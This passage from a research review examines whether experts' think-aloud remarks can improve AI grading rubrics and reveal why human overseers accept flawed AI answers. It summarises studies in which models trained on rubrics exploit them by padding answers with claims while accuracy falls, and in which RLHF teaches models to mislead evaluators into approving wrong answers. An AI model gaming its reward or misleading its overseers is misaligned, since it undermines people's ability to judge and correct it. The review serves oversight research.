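Suppose the original rubric gives 5 points for the right dose, 3 for advice on bleeding and missed doses, and 2 for correctly stating the conditions for halving the dose. Answer A meets the first two criteria but misstates the weight limit, so it scores 8/10, or 0.80. If the developer adds the physician's criterion, worth 5 points, A fails it and drops to 8/15, or 0.53. Suppose also that answer B states the conditions correctly but has no safety advice, and that answer C opens with the wrong dose but gets everything else right.

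| Answer | Original rubric | New criterion with weight 5 | New criterion with weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: right dose in the second paragraph, wrong weight limit | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| B: right dose first, no safety advice | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| C: wrong dose first, otherwise correct | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

The new criterion puts B ahead of A, as the physician did. But with a weight of 5 it also puts C ahead of A, so a model would score higher for a wrong dose in the first sentence than for a right one in the second paragraph. Any weight between 1 and 3 gives a sensible order. The developer can't infer this from the physician's remark, and the physician may not know how much the position of the dose matters to her. Her choices on a large number of pairs would be a better basis for setting the weight.

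A new criterion can also have no effect on training. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 answers to each prompt and rewarded each answer by how many standard deviations its score was above or below the group's average. If all 16 answers fail the new criterion because they put the dose in the second paragraph, adding it with a weight of 5 lowers every score by a third, and the rewards stay the same. The model can learn the criterion only if some of its answers already meet it.

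Before using the criterion, the developer should test it on new cases. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) suggests three measures: coverage, precision and contribution. Suppose the physician silently judges 100 new pairs of answers. The criterion favours one answer in 40 of the pairs, and she prefers that answer in 30 of those 40. The criterion's coverage is 40% and its precision is 75%. Its contribution is how much accuracy the whole rubric loses when the criterion is removed. This could be zero if another criterion, such as brevity, already picks out the same answers.

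### A checklist built from experts' remarks

The most direct test comes from *Think Together and Work Better* (Chu, Kim and Yi, 2025), which presents InteractEval, a system for scoring summaries of news articles. The researchers recruited a journalist, a doctoral student who studied digital journalism, and two lecturers who taught English writing. Over video calls, these experts considered coherence, fluency, factual consistency with the article, and relevance, one at a time. For each quality, they read its definition and four articles with summaries and the summaries' scores. They then said aloud why they thought each summary had earned its score.

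The researchers transcribed the remarks and listed the text features that the experts mentioned. They gave the same material to four language models and asked for features to consider. They call this thinking aloud too, but acknowledge that the models were just responding to a prompt. GPT-4 merged the human and model lists, grouped them under at most five themes per quality, and wrote yes/no questions such as "Are pronouns and references used in the summary clear and consistent?" A model then answered the questions for each new summary. The score was the share of "yes" answers, rescaled to between 1 and 5, so every question had the same weight.

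Chu and colleagues tested the checklists on SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written summaries that human annotators had scored. To save money, they used two 10% samples. They compared InteractEval with several older methods, including G-Eval, in which a model reasons step by step before scoring, and CheckEval, which uses checklists based on themes its developers chose themselves. The table gives rank correlations with the human scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. GPT-4 did the scoring in every row.

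| Method | Coherence | Fluency | Consistency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval | 0.619 | 0.629 | 0.664 | 0.617 | 0.632 |
| CheckEval | 0.573 | 0.632 | 0.706 | 0.570 | 0.620 |
| InteractEval, GPT-4's features only | 0.620 | 0.633 | 0.738 | 0.550 | 0.635 |
| InteractEval, four people and four models, first sample | 0.649 | 0.799 | 0.783 | 0.626 | 0.714 |
| InteractEval, four people and four models, second sample | 0.660 | 0.781 | 0.816 | 0.642 | 0.725 |

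The combined checklists did best on average, with most of the gain in fluency and consistency. Chu and colleagues repeated the procedure with four language specialists and 6,482 essays by English learners. The average correlation was about 0.62, compared with 0.58 for G-Eval.

It is less clear that the experts' speech was responsible. Checklists from four people and checklists from four models did not differ significantly on any of the four qualities. Chu and colleagues conclude that people are better at judging coherence and fluency and models at judging consistency and relevance, but these differences could be due to chance. The combined checklists did significantly better than the human-only ones on consistency, and better than the model-only ones on consistency and fluency. However, they drew on eight contributors instead of four, so adding four more people or four more models might have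 helped as much.

The study also had no group of experts who wrote down their criteria in silence. CheckEval is a poor substitute because its developers worked from the definitions alone, while the InteractEval experts had examples and scores. The examples could account for the whole improvement.

The experts explained scores that other people had given and gave no verdicts of their own, so this was also not classic thinking aloud. Ericsson and Simon's scheme classes such explanation as Level 3. Like Nisbett and Wilson's observers, the experts were guessing at other people's reasons. Their remarks could produce a good checklist without revealing anything about how they judge summaries themselves.

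The merging step could also have removed the most interesting remarks. GPT-4 had instructions to look for recurring themes and drop ambiguous ones. One of the experts' features was that a text should include at least two questions. A reviewer praised it for being specific, but it does not appear in the final fluency checklist. Losing it matters little for news summaries, but a physician's only remark about where to put the dose could be lost in the same way. A developer looking for implicit criteria should keep the rare remarks and test them before merging.

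### How much expert guidance adds

Rubrics as Rewards, by Gunjal and colleagues, gives a better idea of what expert knowledge contributes to training. They had a language model write a separate rubric for each prompt, usually from a reference answer, and used the scores to train a small model. One rubric is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. It requires the answer to recommend about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours, which is much easier to check than "contains correct information". The prompt-specific rubrics worked better than a fixed list of such generic criteria.

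They also compared sources of rubrics using HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. They trained on about 3,500 prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the small model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| A judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| A judge's overall rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
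| Rubrics from a model with no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics from physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics from a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving a model reference answers when it wrote rubrics raised the score by 3.9 percentage points. Gunjal and colleagues present this as the value of expert guidance, although some of their reference answers come from stronger models. The gain also depended on which model wrote the rubrics. When GPT-4o wrote them without reference answers, the score was 34.2%. The physicians' rubrics did no better than the best synthetic ones, even though the test used criteria from the same group of physicians.

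This is discouraging for anyone hoping to sell think-aloud data to developers. If a model can extract most of the useful criteria from a good answer, an hour spent writing good answers may be worth more than an hour of thinking aloud. But HealthBench scores answers only on criteria that physicians wrote down. A model would get no points for meeting a criterion that affects physicians' choices but is missing from their rubrics, even if meeting it helped patients.

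Think-aloud recordings might contribute more by identifying mistakes. Gunjal and colleagues included "pitfall" criteria, which describe errors to avoid, but the score was 37.2% with or without them. They suggest that anticipating the errors that matter is hard for a model and may take human expertise. An expert reading a bad answer only has to notice its errors, and a remark such as "That's the old guideline" is easy to turn into a pitfall criterion.

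Weighting the criteria did not help either, as the score was slightly higher (38.8%) without the labels that marked them as essential, important or optional. In the best-performing version of the system, the judge read all the criteria and gave a single overall rating instead of adding up points. A single rating may protect against mistakes like the one in the apixaban example, because a judge who notices a wrong dose can mark the answer down by more than the equivalent of 5 points. But it also makes it harder to tell which criterion caused a low score.

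*RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) found that a model's unaided rubrics matched physicians' rubrics poorly, and that showing the model physicians' rubrics for similar questions improved the match. Judges were also better at telling good answers from bad ones when they used criteria written for the particular question. But Dhole made the bad answers by telling a model to follow rubrics for unrelated questions. Specific criteria should catch such answers easily, so the advantage may be smaller when both answers are sensible.

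### Cheaper ways to find criteria

Think-aloud studies compete with methods that need much less of an expert's time. Xie and colleagues derived a rubric from just 70 preference pairs. For each pair, a model proposed criteria that might explain the choice, checked whether a judge using them would pick the preferred answer, and revised them if not. The system then discarded overlapping criteria and grouped the remaining 60 or so under five headings. With this rubric, a small model scored 80.91% on RewardBench 2, a test of how well judges recognise better answers. A reward model of the same size, trained on 26 million pairs, scored 78.20%.

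The comparison overstates the effect of the 70 pairs. The rubric added 6.54 points to the small model's score, which would have been about 74% without it, so most of the model's ability to judge came from its earlier training. Still, an expert might give 70 verdicts in an afternoon, and they need no transcription.

Inferring written criteria from annotators' choices is a form of policy capturing that produces sentences instead of numerical weights. Like other forms of policy capturing, it can't separate criteria that always favour the same answer. A few minutes of an annotator thinking aloud might show which one she was using.

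*EVALAGENT* (Wadhwa, Sprague and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to find criteria on the web. The model turns a request, such as one for an academic talk, into searches for advice on how to do it well, then picks the most expert pages and summarises their advice as criteria. Human raters found 58% of these criteria obvious, compared with 78% of those that a model listed on its own, but rated the web-based criteria slightly less useful (2.46 against 2.67 on a three-point scale). The researchers call the web-based criteria implicit because the user's request doesn't mention them. This is a weaker sense of "implicit" than the one that matters for think-aloud research, because the system can find only criteria that an expert has already stated publicly.

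Research papers also contain grading criteria. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, extracted research goals and grading rubrics from published papers and trained a model to write research plans. Machine-learning experts approved 84% of the rubrics and preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the goals. The preference for the plans is better evidence that the rubrics are good, because an expert can approve a sensible criterion without noticing that a more important one is missing.

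Other systems rely almost entirely on models. In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked one model to write criteria in five roles, including a user, an educator and a subject expert. The combined rubrics picked the preferred answer more often than rubrics written from a single point of view, and beat the best alternative by 3.1 to 16.4 percentage points. This shows that a model leaves out criteria it could have written with a different prompt. Researchers should therefore try several prompts before concluding that a think-aloud session revealed something new.

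Rubricon, among the most elaborate of these systems, drafts five rubrics for a prompt and tests them on answers from a stronger and a weaker model. It keeps the draft that best separates the two models' answers, then adds missing criteria and removes bad ones. When used to rank answers, the resulting rubrics agreed with expert-written ones 9% more than the closest competing method's did. Rubricon can also take an expert's rough notes as input, so a developer could give it think-aloud remarks without much extra work.

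But Rubricon's pruning rule could remove some of the criteria that experts care about. Rubricon takes the share of the stronger model's answers that meet a criterion, subtracts the share for the weaker model, and deletes the criterion if the result is below −0.10. Suppose the physician's criterion is that an answer gives the dose in the first sentence. If the stronger model writes longer introductions, 40% of its answers might meet this criterion, compared with 60% of the weaker model's. Rubricon would then delete the criterion as misaligned, because the difference is −0.20. But the stronger model may be worse in this respect, and the developer needs to know that.

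### What transcripts add to choices

The best evidence that speech contains information missing from choices comes from a study of gambling. *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (Xie, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) used data from 72 people who each thought aloud while making 19 choices between risky options. A language model wrote small programs to predict each person's choices and kept trying to improve on its best one. It saw only the person's choices in one condition, and both their choices and what they said in the other. The researchers scored the programs on ten choices the model had not seen.

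The program fitted these choices better for 43 of the 72 participants (59.7%) when the model had seen the transcripts. The average improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.001). A split of 43 to 29 could easily occur by chance, so large improvements for some participants must account for much of the average.

Adding the transcript also changed the type of program for 69.4% of people, often from one that compared the options directly to one that first worked out an overall value for each option. This figure is hard to interpret because the search for programs is partly random. Running it twice on the same choices might also produce different types of program for many people, and the researchers do not report how often that happens.

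If the result carries over to AI evaluation, transcripts could help a developer choose between explanations that fit an overseer's verdicts equally well, such as a preference for accuracy and a preference for length. The benefit may shrink as verdicts accumulate, because the model had only nine choices per person to learn from, and almost any extra information helps when there are so few. Verdicts on 500 pairs would already reveal much more about an overseer's preferences.

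### Training on written reasons

Several teams have trained models on reasons for preferences. These reasons are the closest thing to think-aloud transcripts that reward models have learned from, though they are not thoughts in Ericsson and Simon's sense.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, started from the problem that a model can reach the same verdict as human experts for different reasons. In one example, a user wanted advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The experts preferred answer B because answer A left out the game's name, used hashtags and ran over the limit, though they also found a fault in B. Two models also chose B, but one found three of the experts' four points, while the other found none of them and praised B's emoji.

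The team used a language model to split the reasons in an existing dataset into separate points, then trained a judge to produce both a verdict and a ranked list of reasons. The reward was:

reward = match with the human reasons × (1 if the verdict is correct, 0 if not)

Suppose the annotator gave four reasons and the judge's list contains two of them, in first and third place. The match score is the sum of the precision at those two places divided by four, which gives (1/1 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.42. If the two reasons had come first and second, it would be 0.50. If the judge's verdict is wrong, the reward is zero regardless of the match.

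Judges trained this way beat judges trained only on verdicts by 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another. They also recovered more of the reasons humans gave, 37% compared with 25%. Using the judge to train a language model improved the model's creative writing by 7%. These controlled comparisons are good evidence that written reasons help.

They do not show that the reasons accurately described how annotators decided. An annotator might choose B because it looks tidy, then search for a justification and notice that A is over the character limit. Her reason would misdescribe her thinking but still identify a real fault, and a judge that learned to count characters would improve. Written reasons can therefore be useful for training even if Nisbett and Wilson are right about where they come from. The method also filters out vague subjective remarks before training, so it might remove a comment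 like "big block of text, this one".

Wang and colleagues add that asking annotators for reasons makes them more careful, so they regard reactivity as a benefit. That is reasonable for counting characters, but Wilson and Schooler's results with jam tasters give us reason not to assume it for matters of taste.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar result. Judges trained with human critiques outperformed judges built on the same base model but trained only on outcomes. However, among models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ordinary reward models that output a single number did better than judges that write out their reasoning. Written reasoning may help only when the model is large enough.

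An earlier study, *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024), attached reasons to preference pairs and trained a language model on them directly, without a separate reward model. Adding reasons cut the number of pairs needed by up to two thirds and made the model less prone to wordy answers. Needing fewer pairs would be valuable when a specialist has to judge each one, but the finding is about the benefit of attaching a reason, whether or not it was the annotator's own.

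To test whether think-aloud transcripts improve reward models more than written reasons do, a developer could train three models on the same experts' verdicts for the same pairs. The first would learn from the verdicts alone, the second from verdicts and written reasons, and the third from verdicts and think-aloud transcripts. *RLBFF* (2025) describes a similarly controlled comparison, in which models learn from different forms of feedback on the same prompts and answers. The developer would then check which model best predicted the verdicts experts gave on new pairs without thinking aloud. A fourth model could learn from transcripts shuffled between pairs. If it predicted verdicts as well as the third, the transcripts would be adding only general information about what experts say, and nothing about particular choices.

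A fair test would also give each method the same budget. If a silent comparison takes three minutes and talking adds 20%, then 100 think-aloud comparisons take six hours. If analyzing them takes another six hours at the same hourly rate, the same money would buy 240 silent comparisons, so the transcripts would have to be worth more than 140 extra verdicts.

### When a model satisfies only the criteria that experts voiced

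Training on a rubric can make a model worse at whatever the rubric leaves out. In one medical experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a panel of language models compared answers from before and after training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without it. Using the rubric therefore reversed the panel's preference on at least 64% of prompts. The judges were not physicians, so we can't be sure which verdict a physician would share, but the rubric clearly left out things that affected the judges' preferences when they didn't use it.

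*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) explains how this happened. Just over 90% of the rubric's weight was on criteria for whether an answer contained some piece of information. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, so it met 42.5% of these criteria, up from 27.6%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

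Rubrics from think-aloud transcripts could easily have the same bias. When the physician says "bleeding, bruising, missed doses, fine", a developer can turn the remark into three items that an answer must mention. "Lots of background" is harder to turn into a criterion, because someone has to decide how much is too much. She never mentioned the wrong weight limit, so a rubric based only on her recording would not penalise it. A model could put the dose at the top, list every warning she named, give the wrong limit of 65 kg, and still get full marks.

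Developers have some partial remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, which makes particular criteria harder to exploit but can't add any that the rubric lacked from the start. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faults in the rubric before training starts. Goel and colleagues found that rubric rewards made research plans much longer, so they set a strict length limit and penalised plans that exceeded it. That fix worked without experts having to say that they disliked long plans.

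Experts can also check the result of training. The university team that Szymanski and colleagues observed trained its chatbot further, then asked teaching experts to rank its answers using the agreed criteria and compared their rankings with the automated judge's. Asking experts to choose between answers without the criteria would be a stronger test, because experts who are following a rubric may overlook whatever it leaves out. If the trained model's rubric score goes up while experts increasingly choose the old model's answers, the rubric is missing something. Recording the experts thinking aloud would be useful at that point, since the trained model's answers will contain faults that nobody had seen when the rubric was written.

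## Can think-aloud data show where evaluators are fooled?

An evaluator can comment only on the faults she notices, so the errors a developer most needs to know about may be missing from her transcript. The transcript can still help explain why she accepted a bad answer, but usually only if the researcher already knows the answer is bad.

### Three ways to accept a bad answer

An overseer may approve a flawed answer because she never checked the flawed part, checked it and thought it was right, or noticed the flaw and discounted it. The approval would look the same in the training data each time, but the remedies differ. More time might help if she isn't checking, but not if she has the facts wrong.

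In the invented apixaban case, answer A put the weight limit for halving the dose at 65 kg instead of 60 kg. Suppose three physicians each read answer A on its own and approve it.

| What happened | Invented remark | What a researcher could infer |
|---|---|---|
| She didn't check the limit | "Lots of background... two point five, there it is. Okay." | She was looking for the dose and may have skipped the rest |
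| She checked it and misjudged it | "Eighty or over, sixty-five kilos or under. Yep." | She read the sentence and believed it |
| She noticed the error and discounted it | "Sixty-five? I thought it was sixty. Must have changed." | She remembered the right limit but deferred to the answer |

Think-aloud data is most useful for studying the physician who notices the error but discounts it. Her doubt doesn't affect her verdict, so the recording may be the only evidence of it. The recording also shows how she dismissed the doubt. If she had said, "That's wrong, but she's only 58 kilos," she would have been right that the error was harmless for this patient.

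It is harder to tell from speech that someone didn't check, because a physician who says nothing about a sentence may still have read it. But some people say they are skipping the references, and eye or mouse tracking can show whether someone looked.

The physician who misjudges the limit is the hardest to detect because she would say "yep" in the same tone if the answer had given the correct limit. A researcher who didn't know the limit would code her remark as a successful check.

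### Planting errors in advance

A seeded error is a flaw that a researcher places in an output to see whether an evaluator notices it. The researcher might take a correct answer about apixaban, change 60 kg to 65 kg, and mix the altered answer in with ordinary ones. Anyone reading the transcript then knows which sentence contains the error and what the evaluator should have said about it.

Some overseers should also see the unaltered answers, because a person who rejected everything would appear to catch every error. Suppose overseers reject 70% of answers with a planted error and 30% of the same answers without one. If their other reasons for rejecting an answer are unrelated to the error, the share of errors they caught is:

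(0.70 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.57

The other rejections of flawed answers were for unrelated reasons, such as length. This estimate also shows roughly how often overseers notice an error without mentioning it. If they mention the planted error in only 45% of the flawed answers, they probably notice it in about another 12%.

Seeded errors can reveal only the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant. If all cardiologists share a false belief, a cardiologist who prepares the test will not plant it as an error. Planting too many errors could also make overseers more suspicious than they are in normal work.

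Experience does not fully protect evaluators from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40 images. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These figures show how often the radiologists were wrong, but not whether they had looked carefully, misread the image, or given up a correct opinion.

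### Physicians who received wrong advice

Think-aloud data can help separate these possibilities, as Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues (2020) showed in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?* In their main experiment, 47 medical students and newly qualified doctors examined chest scans for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Each diagnosed one patient without advice, one with a correct AI diagnosis, and one with an incorrect one. The researchers told them that the AI was right 90% of the time. In the cases with advice, participants could also see a table of lung measurements, and both the table and the scan always pointed to the right diagnosis.

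Participants were right in 77% of cases without advice, 90% with correct advice, and 55% with wrong advice. Of the 44 who noticed the wrong advice, 20 gave the wrong diagnosis. The researchers could also tell from what participants said what most of them had thought before responding to the AI. Eight had initially reached the same wrong diagnosis as the AI, and 36 had reached the right one. If all eight kept their diagnosis, 12 of the 20 mistakes came from people who had been right and changed their minds.

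The AI may have had little to do with some of the other eight. Participants were wrong in 23% of cases without advice, so we would expect about ten of 44 to make a mistake on their own. But one participant clearly started from the AI's diagnosis. This participant said that part of a healthy patient's lung looked fairly normal, but still diagnosed COPD and admitted that the system had made the decision.

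Others noticed the conflict and deferred to the AI. One woman said she would have diagnosed COPD, wondered whether she or the tool was more accurate, and went with the tool. Another said, "if in doubt, I would trust the AI." A third participant found signs of COPD but settled on emphysema, a kind of lung damage that often accompanies it, because that diagnosis was easier to reconcile with the AI's advice. This participant noticed the conflict and then reinterpreted the evidence to remove it, which combines discounting and misjudging.

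The recordings also revealed poor reasons for correct decisions. One participant rejected the AI's wrong advice because they mistakenly thought the computer had displayed the scan incorrectly. In a table of results this would count as a success, but the same reasoning could lead someone to dismiss good advice. People who explained the advice away reported about as much confidence as those who weighed it carefully (averages of 3.34 and 3.30), while those who simply deferred to the AI averaged 1.81. A developer might therefore use low confidence to find people who discount their own judgment, but confident people may still have reasoned poorly.

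The researchers also recorded 12 radiologists with about nine years' experience on average. The radiologists showed the same patterns of reasoning as the novices and were not significantly more accurate when the advice was wrong, though a group of 12 is too small to rule out a real difference. The researchers identified these patterns from interviews, questionnaires and video as well as speech, so the transcripts alone might have been harder to classify.

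### Scientists checking answers about their own papers

These physicians were using AI advice to make their own decisions. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* by Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) is closer to an overseer's work. In this study, scientists judged a system that answers questions about research papers. The team first had two scientists ask 68 questions about their own papers and criticise the answers. The team then used these criticisms and later interviews to develop a scheme of 20 error patterns in seven categories: incorrect answers, made-up content, incomplete answers, misread questions, failures to combine sources, formatting problems, and system failures.

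Ten other scientists and engineers, with 10 to 45 years of research experience, then tested the scheme. Each wrote 12 questions about three of their own papers. In a two-hour session, they read the system's answers for the first time and said their reactions aloud. They began without guidance, then went through a checklist of 34 questions based on the scheme. The table shows how many experts identified certain errors in each part.

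| Error | Without guidance | With the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreting the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Missing the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Using too many words | 8 | 0 |
| Leaving out important references | 2 | 3 |
| Inventing page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Making up citation details | 1 | 8 |

The second column appears to count mainly errors that an expert had not already raised. For made-up citation details, such as false author names or journal titles, the researchers list eight experts in their table but only five in their text. By either count, far more experts found these errors when a question directed them to look. Only one found them without guidance, and that was by chance, after noticing mistakes in his or her own name.

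All ten experts checked answers against the papers and were strict about numbers and technical terms, but only one set out to check the citations. Most of the others evidently didn't check them, since people who know their own papers can recognise a false author list when they look at it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the experts didn't know language models often invent citations, and that checking them would have taken too long.

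The experts had also seen the answers once before they used the checklist, so some of the improvement could come from a second reading. Rereading seems unlikely to explain much of the improvement for citations, because it should also have revealed more of the other errors. A group that reread the answers without the checklist would show how much rereading helped. The researchers did not report how many errors the answers contained in total, so we can't calculate the share that the experts missed. The answers came from a small, older model, and current systems may make different mistakes.

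The experts' remarks could be more informative than a score. One expert asked how a type of optical component is made, and the AI described its properties and uses instead. The expert noted that most of the answer was true but none of it answered the question. If the expert had only marked the answer as wrong, a developer might have looked for a false statement.

Knowing the papers also helped the experts notice what was missing. Eight of the ten scientists noticed without guidance that an answer had missed the main point, but an overseer who had never read the paper would have had little chance of doing so. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted notes in dentistry and wider healthcare, points out that omissions can be harder to spot than false statements because the reader has to notice that something is absent. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*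 describes a related mistake, in which clinicians fail to act because the AI did not prompt them to.

### When there is no agreed answer

Experts sometimes have to make decisions when nobody can say for certain which option is best. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) studied such decisions in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*. They recorded 24 intensive-care clinicians as they chose treatments for four patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For three of the patients, an AI system recommended how much fluid to give and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure.

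The researchers' analysis of the transcripts implies that the AI affected 27 of 72 decisions, or 38%, which is more influence than a comparison of choices suggests. Clinicians made the same choice as the AI about 42% of the time when they saw its recommendation, compared with 33% when they saw none. Half the clinicians accepted some parts of the advice and rejected or postponed others. One, for example, agreed with giving a drug but wanted to try fluids first, which a simple comparison of choices would have recorded as disagreement.

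The transcripts can't show influence that people didn't voice. In a later study, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked 25 physicians to explain their thinking as if teaching trainees. This method is closer to relaxed than to classic thinking aloud. The physicians often agreed with the AI but denied that it had affected them.

A comparison between groups can test such denials. For one patient, every version of the AI display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid from the body. Of the 19 physicians who saw one of these displays, 12 considered giving diuretics, compared with one of the six who saw no AI information. This suggests that the display led some of them to consider diuretics, though with so few people the difference could be due to chance (p is about 0.07 on an exact test). An AI plan surprised some physicians at first, but they then thought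 of new reasons to follow it. Without an agreed answer, we can't tell whether they had been misled or had learned something.

The researchers dealt with this problem in a larger experiment, reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026). Before the experiment, five sepsis experts rated every possible treatment for six difficult cases. The AI's advice was often poor, and always following its top recommendation would have led to the best treatment in only 31.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw that recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for physicians without AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

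The advice still influenced the physicians. They chose the exact treatment the AI recommended 26.8% of the time, up from 8.0% without the advice, and this increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. Some physicians were probably misled even though the group did well overall. The 228 participants did not think aloud, so we don't know whether those who accepted poor advice had doubts about it. Recording some physicians thinking aloud on the same cases would provide evidence of their reasoning where the correct answers are already known.

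### Analysts and programmers

Checking an AI system's method may not be enough to find its mistake. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) observed 22 professional analysts checking prepared AI analyses. The analysts often began by working out what the AI had done. Once they noticed a problem, they turned to checking whether the resulting data made sense.

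In the researchers' invented example, an analyst asks an AI how many different products customers bought in November and later returned. The AI counts individual items instead and answers five, when the correct answer is two. The analyst reads its explanation, skims the code, and accepts the result. If he had thought aloud, he might have said, "November, returned, add them up, fine." Someone who knew the right answer could then see that he had followed the steps without asking whether the AI should be adding up individual items.

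In *From Delegation to Action Approval (2026)*, a survey of developers who use AI coding agents, 51% said it was difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code these agents produce. A survey like this can show that developers struggle to review this code, but not which errors they miss or why.

People may also have sensible reasons for checking only part of an output. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of healthcare professionals, found that they verified 70% of AI-drafted text on average. The researchers acknowledge that experienced users might have had good reason to skim the rest, or might have been careless. A recording could help distinguish the two. A doctor who says "that's just the address block" is choosing to skip it, but one who scrolls past a list of medicines without comment may be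 careless.

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues came close to a full test with programmers in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026). They tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners reviewing four short programs. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated and varied which parts had the label. Participants spent up to 60% longer looking at the more complex code when it had the label, although they did not scan it more closely. In interviews afterwards, 20 of the 32 said they had judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria.

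These reports are compatible with the eye movements, since someone can look at code for longer without changing their criteria. But the researchers planted faults in the code and did not score whether anyone found them, so we don't know whether the extra time helped, or whether people who missed a fault had looked straight at it. Recording speech and counting the missed faults would have let the researchers distinguish all three ways of accepting bad code.

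### Answers trained to win approval

Evaluators' mistakes can also affect the next model, because developers train models to produce answers that people approve. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the consequences in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct, then compared the verdicts with known answers. Training on human preferences did not make the model better at the tasks, but it raised the rate at which people accepted its wrong answers by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems.

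Later research has found a similar problem with automated judges. In the medical experiment described in the previous section, training a model on a rubric raised its rubric scores while its answers became less factually correct. The 2026 studies of physicians, scientists and programmers add evidence about how people check AI output. But none compared the same model before and after training, so they don't show whether Wen and colleagues' result still holds for current models.

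Wen and colleagues measured how many more wrong answers people accepted, but a think-aloud version of their study could investigate why. If people more often skipped the flawed part of the trained model's answers, shorter answers or more time might help. If they read the flawed part and believed it, they would probably need an independent source of facts.

Some people do become very good at one task, telling AI-written text from human writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked annotators to decide whether people or AI had written each of 300 articles, and to explain each decision in a paragraph. The majority verdict of five people who often used language models for writing was wrong on only one article. They had no special training or feedback.

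Each person may have been less accurate than the majority verdict. If five people are each right 93% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority will be right about 99.7% of the time, which is the rate in this study. Individual accuracy of 93% would still be impressive.

In their explanations, these experts relied heavily on particular words they associated with AI. They also mentioned subtler qualities that are hard for automatic detectors to assess, such as formality, originality and clarity. Policy capturing could test whether these cues influenced their verdicts.

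Recognising AI writing is also a different skill from recognising a false statement. An overseer may know from the style that a model wrote both answers about apixaban and still not know the weight limit. However, the study suggests that experience with AI output can teach people useful cues, so a developer might learn more by recording overseers who have already caught planted errors.

### Do people check more carefully when they talk?

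The main objection to using think-aloud recordings for this purpose is that people may take more care when someone is listening, which would hide the failures researchers want to study. Even an imagined observer can have this effect. In Sivaraman and colleagues' experiment with 228 physicians, one participant spent more time thinking about the patient because the AI felt like someone "watching over me judging my decision."

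One reply is that failures are more worrying when people make them despite being recorded, because a scientist who doesn't check the citations while a researcher is listening probably won't check them alone. This makes sense if recording only makes people more careful. But talking can also distract them, as earlier experiments showed, and a distracted overseer may miss an error she would have caught in silence.

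More seriously, extra care may prevent some failures more than others. Suppose silent overseers accept 50 of 100 flawed answers because they don't check 25, misjudge 20, and discount the errors in 5. If thinking aloud makes them check 15 more answers and they catch the errors in all 15, they will accept only 35. The recordings will show 10 unchecked answers and 20 misjudged ones. A developer would conclude that overseers mainly lack knowledge, when in normal work they most often fail to check.

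If people judging silently missed seeded errors 50 times and people thinking aloud missed the same errors 35 times, the comparison would show that talking reduced total misses, but not which kind of miss became less common. To find out, the researcher could track both groups' eye or mouse movements and compare how often people skipped the flawed part.

Researchers can also use the recordings to decide which errors to plant, and then measure how often people miss them in ordinary work. Martin-Boyle and colleagues' recordings suggest that scientists tend not to check citations. A developer could put false citations in a few otherwise sound answers, have other scientists judge them silently, and count how many of those answers they approve. Thinking aloud would not affect the count. If the scientists approved many of the answers, the developer could have software check the citations before an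 overseer sees the answer.

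## How to run and code a study of AI evaluators

One study could test all five questions by having experts judge the same AI outputs under three sets of instructions. For example, a team studying how physicians compare chatbot answers about medicines could randomly assign each physician to judge in silence, to voice her thoughts without explaining them, or to explain her reasons before each choice.

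### Three groups and two sets of cases

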